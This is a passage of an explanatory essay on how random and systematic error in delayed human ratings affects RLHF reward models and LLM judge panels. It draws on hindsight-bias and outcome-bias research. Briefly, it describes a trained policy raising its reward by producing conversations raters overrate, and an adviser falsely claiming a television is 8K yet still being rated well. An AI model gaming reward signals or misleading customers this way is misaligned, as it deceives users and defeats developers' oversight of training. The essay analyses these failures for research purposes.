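# Random and Systematic Error in Delayed Human Judgments Used to Train AI

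## Delayed human judgments as training targets, and two kinds of error

Many AI systems, especially chatbots, learn partly from people's judgments of what they do. A person picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer, and training then makes the system more likely to produce the kinds of answers people favoured. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The person usually judges an answer right away, before anyone has acted on it. A delayed judgment is made later, after the person has seen some of what happened next. It can draw on facts that nobody had at the time, but people still make mistakes. Some of these errors are random and vary in direction, while others are systematic and repeatedly lean the same way. A system that learns from the judgments may respond quite differently to the two kinds.

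A shopping adviser makes a convenient example. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built one for a customer who wants, say, a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture. The chatbot has the specifications of three sets. The customer does not, and has to ask. After the conversation the customer buys one of the three or none, and can rate the adviser there and then. The customer can also rate it a second time, once the television is standing in the living room. (In their study with human participants Liang and colleagues shipped no televisions. They told buyers whether the item met the requirement and then asked for the second rating.)

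### From ratings to a trained system

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) briefly describes the three usual stages of RLHF. Developers first take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on selected examples of requests and good responses. Next, human raters compare pairs of responses to the same request, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any response with a single number. In the last stage, developers train the language model, now called the policy, on many requests to make responses that the reward model scores highly more likely. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model.

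The second stage turns choices into numbers with a formula that goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then it implies that a rater will prefer A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding one point to every answer's score would not change the probabilities.

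A reward model is useful because the policy needs far more scores than people can supply. The model can score behaviour that nobody has rated, which removes the need to ask a person after every step, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each of their advisers, and even these came from a large language model playing the customer. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves, but the judgments still determine what counts as a good answer.

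### Four kinds of judgment to train on

At the end of the chat the customer has not seen the television, so the rating depends on a guess about how the purchase will turn out. Liang and colleagues define the value of this foresight judgment as the benefit the person expects given their beliefs at the time, which the conversation has just shaped. If the adviser wrongly tells the customer that a set has 8K resolution, and the customer believes it, the rating will be as high as if the statement were true.

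A few weeks later, the customer has watched the television and can give a judgment without guessing whether the picture is 8K. But the customer has seen the consequences of only one choice. Someone who bought nothing because the adviser undersold a good set may never find out that it was good. Accordingly, the non-buyers in the study by Liang and colleagues learned nothing new before their second rating. There are also always some consequences that come after the rating. If the screen is going to fail in its third year, a customer rating it in the first month still has to predict its reliability. Waiting for outcomes also pauses training, and real customers have to live with the bad purchases.

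Developers can avoid the wait by having a model generate a plausible outcome and showing it to the judge, an approach known as hindsight simulation. The judge might read that the set has arrived and turns out to be 4K only, then rate the chat. The judge can misread the simulated outcome, which can also be wrong itself.

The fourth possible target is a prediction of what people will later say. If the shop has kept thousands of old chats with the ratings customers gave after delivery, a model trained on these records can read a new chat and predict the rating the customer will give next month. Any reward model predicts judgments, but a rater could check a predicted end-of-chat rating in a minute. Nobody can yet give the rating that this model predicts, and training can use the prediction straight away without anyone ever giving it. One proposal extends this idea by training systems towards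 the answers that people will call best in hindsight. In either case, the output is a forecast of the customer's opinion of the advice, which may differ from a forecast of whether the advice was good.

### Splitting a judgment into quality, bias and noise

Whichever of the four a developer chooses, the resulting number can be written as

y = u(x) + b(x) + e.

Here x is the item being judged, in the form the learner receives it, such as the text of the chat. The term u(x) is the target quality, which the judgment is supposed to measure; b(x) is the bias, or systematic error, for cases like x; and e is random error, which averages zero over repeated judgments of the same x.

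The total error can be calculated in an artificial shop. Liang and colleagues set the customer's true benefit at 0 for buying nothing and at −1 for buying something that fails the requirement. The benefit of a suitable purchase is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price the customer paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have done gives 0.8. They also rescale satisfaction ratings from one to five stars to run from −1 to 1. If a customer who requires an 8K set buys a 4K one, believing it is 8K, the true benefit is −1. Five stars at the end of the chat is a judgment of 1, for a total error of 2. If the customer drops to two stars after delivery, the judgment becomes −0.5 and the error 0.5. Separating bias from noise in either error would require many customers, or at least many ratings, for the same chat.

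If we define b(x) as the average gap between judgment and target quality over every judgment of x that might have been collected, then the remainder, e, averages zero by definition. We still have to assume what counts as a repeated judgment and what u is.

Measurement science has long made the same distinction. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of the error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement, and systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably. To find the random part in human feedback, Metz and colleagues suggest asking about the same item several times and looking at the spread. To find bias, they need an outside reference, such as a set of items whose correct scores the experimenters already have. If a thousand customers all believe the same false claim about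 a television, their judgments will agree closely, so comparing them with one another won't reveal the error.

Sometimes there may be no single u. Customers may disagree about whether an adviser was helpful or pushy without any of them being mistaken. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by giving each rater a personal truth, made up of a shared value and a stable individual difference. A rater can still make errors relative to their own personal truth. In the dataset the paper analyses, four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label, then returned two months later to assess the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. Chew and colleagues count a label as an error if the person who gave it later rejects it, whatever the other three think. A developer of the shopping adviser has to decide whether u means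 helpfulness to the average customer, in which case personal taste is part of the error, or helpfulness to the particular customer, in which case taste is part of what the system should learn.

### Why the split is relative

A strict judge who takes a star off everything can introduce either random or systematic error, depending on who else is judging.

Chew and colleagues divide the error in a label into parts that belong to the item, the rater and the moment, such as a lapse of attention. If one judge rates every chat, that judge's severity affects every rating, and more ratings by the same person won't remove it. If the shop draws a new judge at random for each rating, severity varies from one rating to the next and behaves like any other scatter. For example, severity might vary between judges with a standard deviation of half a star around an average of zero, while momentary lapses add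 a standard deviation of one star. Averaging 25 independent ratings by a single judge would reduce the error from lapses to 0.2 stars but leave all of that judge's own severity, typically about half a star. Averaging one rating each from 25 judges would reduce the combined error from both sources to about 0.22 stars, with no fixed offset.

Laboratories have the same difficulty. Standards Malaysia's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2002), an unchanged adoption of a 1994 international standard, also writes a result as a sum of three terms, y = m + B + e. The term B is constant as long as one laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions, and takes a different value in another laboratory. This closely resembles the case of judges, except that m is the general average over laboratories and need not equal the true value. It therefore includes any error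 that all laboratories share, which belongs in b in the equation for judgments.

*Classification of Components of Uncertainty*, from the US standards institute NIST, states that whether a component of uncertainty is random or systematic depends on how the quantity is used, and that a change of use can turn either kind into the other.

How chats are assigned to judges also matters. If one strict judge rates every chat and takes a star off each, the ranking doesn't change. But suppose the shop sends all its long chats to the strict judge and all its short ones to a lenient colleague. If the training data doesn't identify the judges, a model will learn to predict lower ratings for long chats, and nothing in the data will distinguish the judge's strictness from a real dislike of long chats.

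Whether an error is random or systematic also depends on the learner's input. Suppose customers take a star off the adviser's rating when a delivery is late, even though the adviser does not control delivery. If the learner receives only the text of the chat, and lateness is unrelated to the text, the lost stars look like noise. If the input also includes the seller's name, and one seller is always late, the same lost stars become predictable and count as bias against that seller. In symbols, if a hidden circumstance z adds an error h(z), the average of h(z) among cases with the same x belongs to b(x), and only the remainder belongs to e. Leaving out the seller's name may not remove the bias, because the text may reveal who the seller is.

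A rater's mood could cause either kind of error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that long exposure to distressing material changes which responses raters prefer. If such effects are independent across raters and centred on the judgment each rater would otherwise give, they add random noise. If working conditions push many raters the same way for months, averaging their judgments does not remove the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not claim to have shown that this happens in any deployed system's training data, but their example shows why it is hard to classify tiredness or mood as random error without knowing which raters were affected and when.

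### Fitting a predictor and optimising a policy

Developers use judgments for two purposes. The first is to fit a predictor that takes a chat and outputs the rating a person would give. The chats have already taken place, so the cases are fixed and the predictor only has to match their ratings. If it does so perfectly on average, its output is u(x) + b(x).

The second job is to train a policy against that output. The cases are no longer fixed, because the policy produces the chats. It can raise its score by giving better advice, which increases u, or by having more of the kind of conversation that customers overrate, which increases b, and the score does not distinguish between them. A bias that affects one chat in a thousand makes the predictor only slightly less accurate, but training may lead the policy to imitate that chat.

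Random error can also become systematic between the two jobs. Suppose that a handful of customers who happened to be in a good mood all rated chats in which the adviser said "great choice". With more data this coincidence would average out, but the shop's data are limited, so the fitted reward model scores the phrase a little too high. The extra score is then a fixed property of the reward model, and the policy receives it every time it uses the phrase. NIST describes this kind of conversion of random error into bias.

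Besides measuring how accurate delayed judgments are, we therefore need to check whether each error in them averages out, carries over unchanged, or grows. We need to check this both when the developer fits a predictor to the judgments and when a policy trains against that predictor.

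## How much expert judges disagree, and how much error they share

An organisation can measure how much its judgments depend on who makes them by giving the same cases to many of its professionals and comparing their answers. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) calls this a noise audit and describes audits at two financial firms, with about 70 professionals in one and about 50 in the other. Managers wrote realistic case files. The professionals all worked on them on the same day, so that word of the exercise could not leak, and did not know that the study was about consistency. Each spent about half a day putting a dollar value on two to four cases.

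For every pair of employees, the researchers divided the difference between their two figures by the average of the two. If one employee says $600 and another says $1,000, the difference is $400, the average is $800, and the pair scores 50%. The average score was 48% in one firm and 60% in the other, while executives had expected 5% to 10%. No case scored below 34%. Employees with five or more years in the job differed from one another about as much, by 46% and 62%.

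These percentages measure the gap between two people's answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, an average gap of 48% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 43%. So even if the staff were right on average about a case worth $100,000, roughly a third of them would miss by more than $43,000.

The 2021 book *Noise*, by Kahneman and two co-authors, reports an audit of an insurance company. Underwriters, who set the price of a policy, differed from one another by a median of 55%, and claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, by 43%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). The median guess among 828 executives from various industries had been 10%. Olivier Sibony, a co-author of the book, told McKinsey Quarterly in *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that analysts at an investment firm differed by 44% on average when they valued the same company from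 the same accounts.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Two underwriters may differ because one always charges more, because they weigh a particular risk differently, or because one of them is having a bad morning. We can write the judgment that judge j gives of case i on occasion t as

y = m(i) + L(j) + P(i, j) + O(i, j, t).

Here m(i) is the average over all judges, which includes any bias they share. L(j) is the judge's overall severity, P(i, j) is that judge's lasting reaction to this kind of case, and O(i, j, t) is whatever differs from one occasion to the next. Kahneman and his co-authors call the spread in these last three terms level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise. If the terms are unrelated to one another, their squares add up:

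(system noise)² = (level noise)² + (stable pattern noise)² + (occasion noise)².

*Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) applies the scheme to cancer doctors. One doctor may consistently draw larger treatment areas than a colleague, which is level noise. Differences in how doctors respond to one subtype of tumour are pattern noise, and the effects of tiredness or time pressure are occasion noise.

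A survey of US federal judges shows how large the first two can be. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) reports interviews with 264 judges in the autumn of 1979. Each judge sentenced the same sixteen imaginary offenders for bank robbery or fraud, using any combination of prison, supervision and a fine. A card gave seven facts about each case, such as the offender's age, the offender's criminal record and the sum involved.

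The average prison term was 84 months. Among the 208 judges included in the analysis, the facts of the case accounted for 45% of the variance in prison terms, and the judge's overall severity for 21%. Another 22.8% came from judges reacting differently to particular facts, above all to whether the crime was robbery or fraud. More complicated combinations accounted for the remaining 11% or so. A defendant's prison term therefore depended about as much on the judge as on the case. The judge mattered far more for fines and supervised time, where the facts of the case explained only 4% and 1% of the variance, respectively.

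Clancy and colleagues warn against reading the numbers as measurements of real courts, where judges know more about a case than the seven facts given in the study. The study also did not measure how much a judge's sentences vary over time. Each judge sentenced all sixteen cases in one interview of about ninety minutes, so a judge who was unusually harsh that day would appear to be harsh in general.

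Researchers measure occasion noise by giving the same person the same case twice. Kahneman and colleagues cite two such studies. In one, software developers estimated the time needed for the same task on two separate days, and their estimates differed by 71% on average. In the other, pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, and their two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.61. Because each pathologist's ratings were compared with their own earlier ones, differences in training or schools of thought cannot explain this scatter.

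Inconsistency also limits how well two people can agree. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) uses a formula that puts the correlation between two judges at roughly G × R₁ × R₂. G measures how similarly the judges weigh the facts, which is called their policy, and each R measures how consistently one judge applies their own policy. In one study the paper describes, 16 insurance managers assessed files on job applicants, and their consistency ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. Even with identical policies, two managers at the top of that range would have a correlation of only about 0.49.

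Doherty and colleagues object to calling the stable part of the disagreement "noise". They argue that a judge's policy reflects values, training and experience, and that two policies may differ because of an honest difference of opinion. The sentencing study supports them. When interviewers asked what a sentence was for, some judges wanted to deter other people from crime and some wanted to rehabilitate the offender. A majority named the same goal in only three of the sixteen cases. Judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets tended to give longer terms, and it's hard to call them or the other judges mistaken without first deciding what prison is for.

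An organisation can make that decision openly. Doherty and colleagues describe how the US agency that regulates trucking found its investigators setting different fines for identical violations. Facilitators had the investigators set fines for the same cases, showed them how much weight each was giving to factors such as past conduct, and helped them agree on a common formula. This removed a source of disagreement, but the formula records only the preferences the investigators agreed on, so it doesn't refute someone who thinks the fines are too low.

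A developer who collects one rating per chat can't separate the three kinds of noise, though they don't all have the same effect on a model trained on the ratings. Among 116 of the federal judges, attitudes and region accounted for about 40% of the differences in average prison terms, with southern judges giving longer ones. A model given the court's region would therefore learn some of the variation counted as noise in an audit.

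### Committees and people who rate AI

Decisions that pool several opinions can still vary considerably, though they should be steadier than those of individuals. In 2014, to test the conference's reviewing, the organisers of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Each accepted about a quarter of the papers, so if both had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on about 37.5%. The disagreements were split about evenly between papers accepted by only one committee and papers accepted by only the other, so each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

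The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report disagreement on 23% of them and again estimate that a second run would replace about half of the accepted papers. It is a little surprising that the result was so stable, because the field had grown enormously in between.

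*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) also compares the reviewers' quality scores from the older experiment with how often the papers were cited over the next seven years. The scores did not correlate with citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers, which their authors often published elsewhere. The reviewers could apparently recognise weak papers but not rank good ones, though citations are only a rough measure of a paper's worth.

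People who rate the work of AI systems disagree to a similar degree. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experienced professionals to compare pieces of work from their own occupations without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Two professionals agreed about 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with a professional about 66% of the time. The grader came within five points of a second expert, but these figures measure only agreement with experts, whose preferences may themselves be wrong.

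### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose every comparison has one right answer and two raters agree on 71% of them. Exactly one rater is right on each of the other 29%, but when they agree, they could both be right or both be wrong. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 14.5% to 85.5%. If they were equally skilled and their mistakes were independent, each would be right about 82% of the time, but we can't tell from the agreement rate whether their mistakes are independent.

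Similarly, averaging 12 independent numerical ratings reduces the scatter to 29% of a single rating's but leaves the bias unchanged. Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman as expecting that, with 12 underwriters assessing the same risk, "you would eliminate the noise" and be left with bias. He is right about the bias, but some of the noise would remain.

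How much error survives depends on how much of it the judges share. Suppose that n judges rate each case, that one judge's errors have variance s² across cases, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the sum of their errors contains n variances, each s², and n(n − 1) covariances, each rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

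With r = 0 this is s²/n, which shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. With any positive r, the panel's error variance never falls below rs². In the notation of the previous section, if each judge's error is a bias b(x) that all the judges share plus independent random error e, then r is the fraction of the error variance that comes from b(x), and adding judges averages out only e.

The correlation r is between judges' errors, not their ratings. Ratings should be correlated because good judges all rate good work highly, so a high correlation between ratings may reflect skill or a shared mistake.

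We can also ask how many independent judges would do as well as the panel. If m independent judges give a variance of s²/m, setting this equal to the expression above yields

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Survey statisticians have long used a formula for the effective number of judges, which is the number of judges with uncorrelated errors that a panel is equivalent to. This number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between the judges' errors. Kahneman cited Google as an example of good practice because at least four people assess each job candidate independently, and said that this cuts the standard deviation of error by at least a factor of two. Four judges achieve a factor of two only if their errors are uncorrelated. With r = 0.2, the factor is about 1.6, and the four are equivalent to 2.5 judges with uncorrelated errors.

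### Nine AI judges, about two votes

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, both to test other models and to supply preferences for training. Asking several models and taking a vote is cheap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effective number of independent judges in such a vote, using nine models from seven model families. One test was RewardBench, a collection of pairs of chatbot responses in which one response is known to be better. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.44, so their effective number was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99. A hundred judges with the same correlation would have an effective number of about 2.24, and no number of them could reach 2.3.

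In Kohli's main test, nine judges read pairs of statements and decided whether the second statement follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it differed from their majority. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges made mistakes at the same rates but independently, the vote was right about 94% of the time.

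All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. In many of these shared mistakes, the judges marked a contradiction where people did not. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies.

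More accurate judges may share even more of their remaining errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared ten judges built from five small models with three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On pairs from RewardBench, the ten judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, making the group equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. On 400 RewardBench pairs, the leading models were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

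The effective number alone is a poor basis for choosing a panel, because its formula describes how the variance of an average shrinks and does not account for how accurate the judges are. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the effective number rose to 3.8, but the panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, against 93.3% for the three leading models.

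The figure of 0.56 also calls for caution because mistakes in the answer key can look like errors the judges share. Researchers find judges' errors by comparing their answers with the key, so when the key is wrong, every judge who is right gets marked wrong. If judges each made independent mistakes on 5% of items and 3% of the key's answers were wrong, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.33, even though they shared no errors. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, which moved the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they did so for the ten judges built from small models, which make so many mistakes that a few bad labels hardly affect the result. For judges who are right more than 90% of the time, errors in the key could account for a good part of the correlation.

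Kohli estimates that human panels are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the AI panels, which suggests that people share fewer errors than models. However, the estimate comes from a simulation that draws ten labels per item from the pooled human labels, so it doesn't track actual people across items. Kohli also defines the correct label as the one most people chose. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading counts as correct and a model that disagrees counts as wrong. The comparison therefore can't show whether people or models have the larger shared bias.

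### What repeated ratings can and cannot reveal

What a developer can learn about errors depends on who rates what, and how often:

| Ratings collected | What they reveal |
|---|---|
| One judge, same cases, two occasions | That judge's occasion noise |
| Many judges, one case, once each | Total disagreement on that case |
| Many judges, same set of cases, once each | Differences in severity, with pattern and occasion noise mixed together |
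| Many judges, same set of cases, two or more occasions | Severity, pattern and occasion noise separately |
| Any of these, plus correct answers | The error all the judges share |

The first four rows don't require correct answers, which makes noise audits practical, but they do require some care. A judge who remembers the first rating may simply repeat it, and judges who talk to each other will seem to agree more than they do. Sibony describes how a meeting drifts towards the boss's view when the boss speaks first. Ratings collected after such a meeting would have little scatter but would still contain the error.

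Calculating the correlation r also takes correct answers, and even then r misses a bias that is the same for every chat. If every customer adds one star, the errors are constant, and a constant has no correlation with anything. The average rating is still a star too high. For a complete account we have to add the square of this fixed bias, B, to the variance derived above, so that the average squared error of a panel is

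B² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Only the last part, s²(1 − r)/n, falls as the panel grows.

Forecasting offers an unusually good standard for judging accuracy, because the event eventually happens or doesn't. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduced the BIN model, using data from a four-year forecasting tournament, sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which people gave probabilities for political and economic events. The model treats each event as depending on a hidden quantity and happening if that quantity ends up above zero. Forecasters base their probabilities on signals about this quantity. Bias is how far their signals lie above or below it on average, information is how closely the signals vary with it, and noise is the variation in the signals that is unrelated to it.

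The model estimates noise and information separately, so it can distinguish a skilled forecaster from a cautious one who says 50% for everything and therefore has no noise and no information. In the tournament, training people in probability, putting them in teams and selecting the best performers all improved accuracy. Satopää and colleagues found that reduced noise contributed consistently to all three improvements, and they attributed roughly half of the gain to it.

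The half of the gain credited to reduced noise may have come partly from errors that would not have averaged out, because the BIN model defines noise as any variation unrelated to the outcome. For example, a forecaster might raise the probability whenever a story has been on the front page, whether or not the coverage is informative. This would count as noise in the BIN model, but the forecaster would do it every time, and other forecasters might do it too. An AI model trained on their forecasts, with the news coverage as part of its input, could learn the habit, which makes it a systematic error by the definitions used here.

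When there is no outcome to wait for, a developer can have trusted experts judge a small set of cases very carefully. Hossain and colleagues recommend using such a set to estimate judges' accuracy and to find the mistakes they share. A hundred cases will reveal an overall bias fairly well. If the errors in a panel's ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the average error over a hundred cases has a standard error of 0.1 stars, so a bias of half a star will be obvious. A bias that affects only one chat in a hundred is easy to miss, because the set will contain about one example of it and may contain none.

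Outcome data can also be incomplete. Kahneman and colleagues point out that loan officers may wait years to see how a loan turned out, and almost never learn what became of the applicants they rejected. The shop in the previous section also lacks outcome data for customers who bought nothing. It can ask buyers for a second rating, but knowing how things turned out can introduce hindsight bias and outcome bias, which many judges may share.

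## What knowing the outcome does to a judgment

A customer who rates the adviser after the television has arrived no longer has to guess how good the picture will be, but knowing the outcome also changes how people judge what came before it. They tend to overestimate how foreseeable the outcome was (hindsight bias). They also tend to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when asked to rate only the decision (outcome bias).

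### Forgetting what it was like not to know

The first experiments on hindsight bias date from 1975. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes three of them. In the first, students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible endings. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which ending had really happened, but for three of them the sentence was false. Students who read only the account gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, compared with 57% among those who read that the British had won. They gave the Gurkhas a 21% chance, compared with 38% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won.

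Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and the reported ending seemed more likely in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the ending also affected which facts the students thought mattered. One sentence in the account said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one group of students, those who had read of a British victory rated that sentence's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who had read no ending rated it at 4.3.

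In the second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it. They still rated that ending 9.2 points more likely, on average, than students who hadn't been given it. In the third, 94 students guessed what other students, who didn't know the ending, had answered, and the increase was 8.7 points. Neither increase differs significantly from the 10.8 points in the first experiment, so the instruction to ignore the ending had little or no effect.

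An average shift of ten points might not change anyone's decision. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether hindsight changes decisions. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. Keeping an operator on duty through the winter would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage, so hiring an operator makes sense if the chance of such a flood exceeds 10% a year. Twenty-five students heard the evidence at a planning meeting before any flood, and six of them (24%) chose to hire an operator. The other 51 heard practically the same testimony at a trial after a flood. Although the judge told them to go by what the city had known at the time, 29 of them (57%) held the city liable for not hiring an operator.

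Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that a trial may prompt people to look for someone to blame, while a planning meeting does not. They add that the students at the meeting may have been the ones who were wrong, if people underestimate dangers that haven't yet occurred. Their experiment shows that the two groups reach different conclusions, but not which group estimated the flood risk better.

Hundreds of studies have examined hindsight bias. Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* cites two meta-analyses, which pool results from 122 and 95 studies. In the second, published in 2004, Guilbault and colleagues found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that about 65% of people who know the outcome would give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't. Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's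 *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, lists a success in 2021, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and failures in 2024 and 2025. Two failures are weak evidence against about a hundred earlier studies, but a developer shouldn't assume that every group of judges will show the effect.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

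Outcome bias can appear even when judges are given all the probabilities. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success.

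The students might have suspected that the doctor knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey used gambles in another experiment and told participants that a fair roulette wheel decided the results. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the choice of a gamble 9.9 points higher if the gamble had paid off. They also rated the decision to turn down a gamble 5 points higher if that gamble would have lost.

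Baron and Hershey asked eight of the first 20 students whether outcomes ought to affect such ratings. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias anyway. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one outcome. Success raised the rating by 1.1 points, from 0.68 to 1.78. Only 44 people thought the outcome was irrelevant, and even they rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success. Ratings also varied more after failures (standard deviation 1.47) than after successes (0.81), so bad outcomes seem to increase disagreement as well as lower the average.

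Knowing the outcome also affects professionals judging work in their own field. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm under anaesthesia. They made a copy of each that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and had 112 practising anaesthetists rate the care. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings calling the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

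In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners scored trainees' reasoning in six written cases. In one case, the trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovers in one version and turns out to have the clot in the other, but the trainee's oversight is the same in both. Across the six cases, the average score was 6.26 out of 10 when the outcome was good and 5.25 when it was bad, which is above the Dutch pass mark of 6 in the first condition and below it in the second.

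Outcome bias seems to be at least partly separate from hindsight bias. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, found that the two affect people's evaluations of a decision independently. *Investigators are human too*, a 2025 study of how people investigate healthcare incidents, found that worse harm led participants to assign more responsibility to staff, though they did not consider the incident any more avoidable. Correcting people's probability estimates may therefore leave outcome bias in place.

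### What people remember

Delayed judgments also depend on memory. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their predictions. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed hadn't. A customer asked a month later whether the adviser's claims had seemed convincing might similarly misremember the conversation to fit the outcome.

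People also summarise past experiences selectively. In a 1996 study, Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman had 154 patients report their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The procedures lasted 4 to 67 minutes, and afterwards the patients rated their total pain. Their ratings closely followed the pain they had reported at the worst moment and in the last three minutes, and were almost unrelated to the length of the procedure.

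In a later randomised trial of 682 patients, Redelmeier, Kahneman and a co-author had doctors leave the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes in about half the cases. The extra minutes were uncomfortable, but less painful than what had come before. Patients who had them remembered the whole examination as less unpleasant than the others did.

The length of a conversation, its worst passage and its ending are all in the transcript, so this isn't random error to a system trained on such ratings. The system can learn that endings affect the ratings a lot and length very little. The ratings are right if the target quality is how the customer will remember the adviser, but biased if it is the customer's total time and annoyance. In that case, a long, tedious chat with a friendly ending will score too well.

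### Is it a mistake to learn from the outcome?

Some philosophers deny that hindsight bias is generally irrational. One of Hedden's reasons, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, is that an outcome is evidence about what the decision-maker knew. A therapist who meets a patient sees and hears things that no short summary can convey, so if the patient later attacks someone, it becomes more likely that there were warning signs. Wittlin makes a similar case for letting courts consider outcomes. In one American lawsuit, a police officer had shot a driver who, he said, had moved as if reaching for a weapon. The driver was unarmed. The majority of the judges thought this irrelevant because the officer couldn't have known it, but the dissenters thought it could help a jury decide how the driver had actually moved.

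Hedden's second reason applies even if the judge has all the evidence available at the time. People are often unsure what a body of evidence supports, and the outcome is a clue. Imagine a juror in the flood case who thinks the testimony supports a yearly risk of either 2% or 14%, and considers the two equally likely. The juror's estimate is 8%, so the city was right not to hire an operator. Then the juror learns that the river flooded in the first winter. A flood is seven times as likely if the risk was 14%, so the odds are now seven to one in favour of 14%, and the estimate rises to 12.5%. The city now looks negligent, although the juror has followed the rules of probability.

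The philosopher Kevin Dorst has defended a general version of this argument. Let q be the probability that a judge should have given an event beforehand, or did give it, and suppose the judge is now unsure what q was. Let A equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then the judge's estimate of q after learning that the event happened is

E(q | A = 1) = E(q) + Cov(q, A) / P(A = 1).

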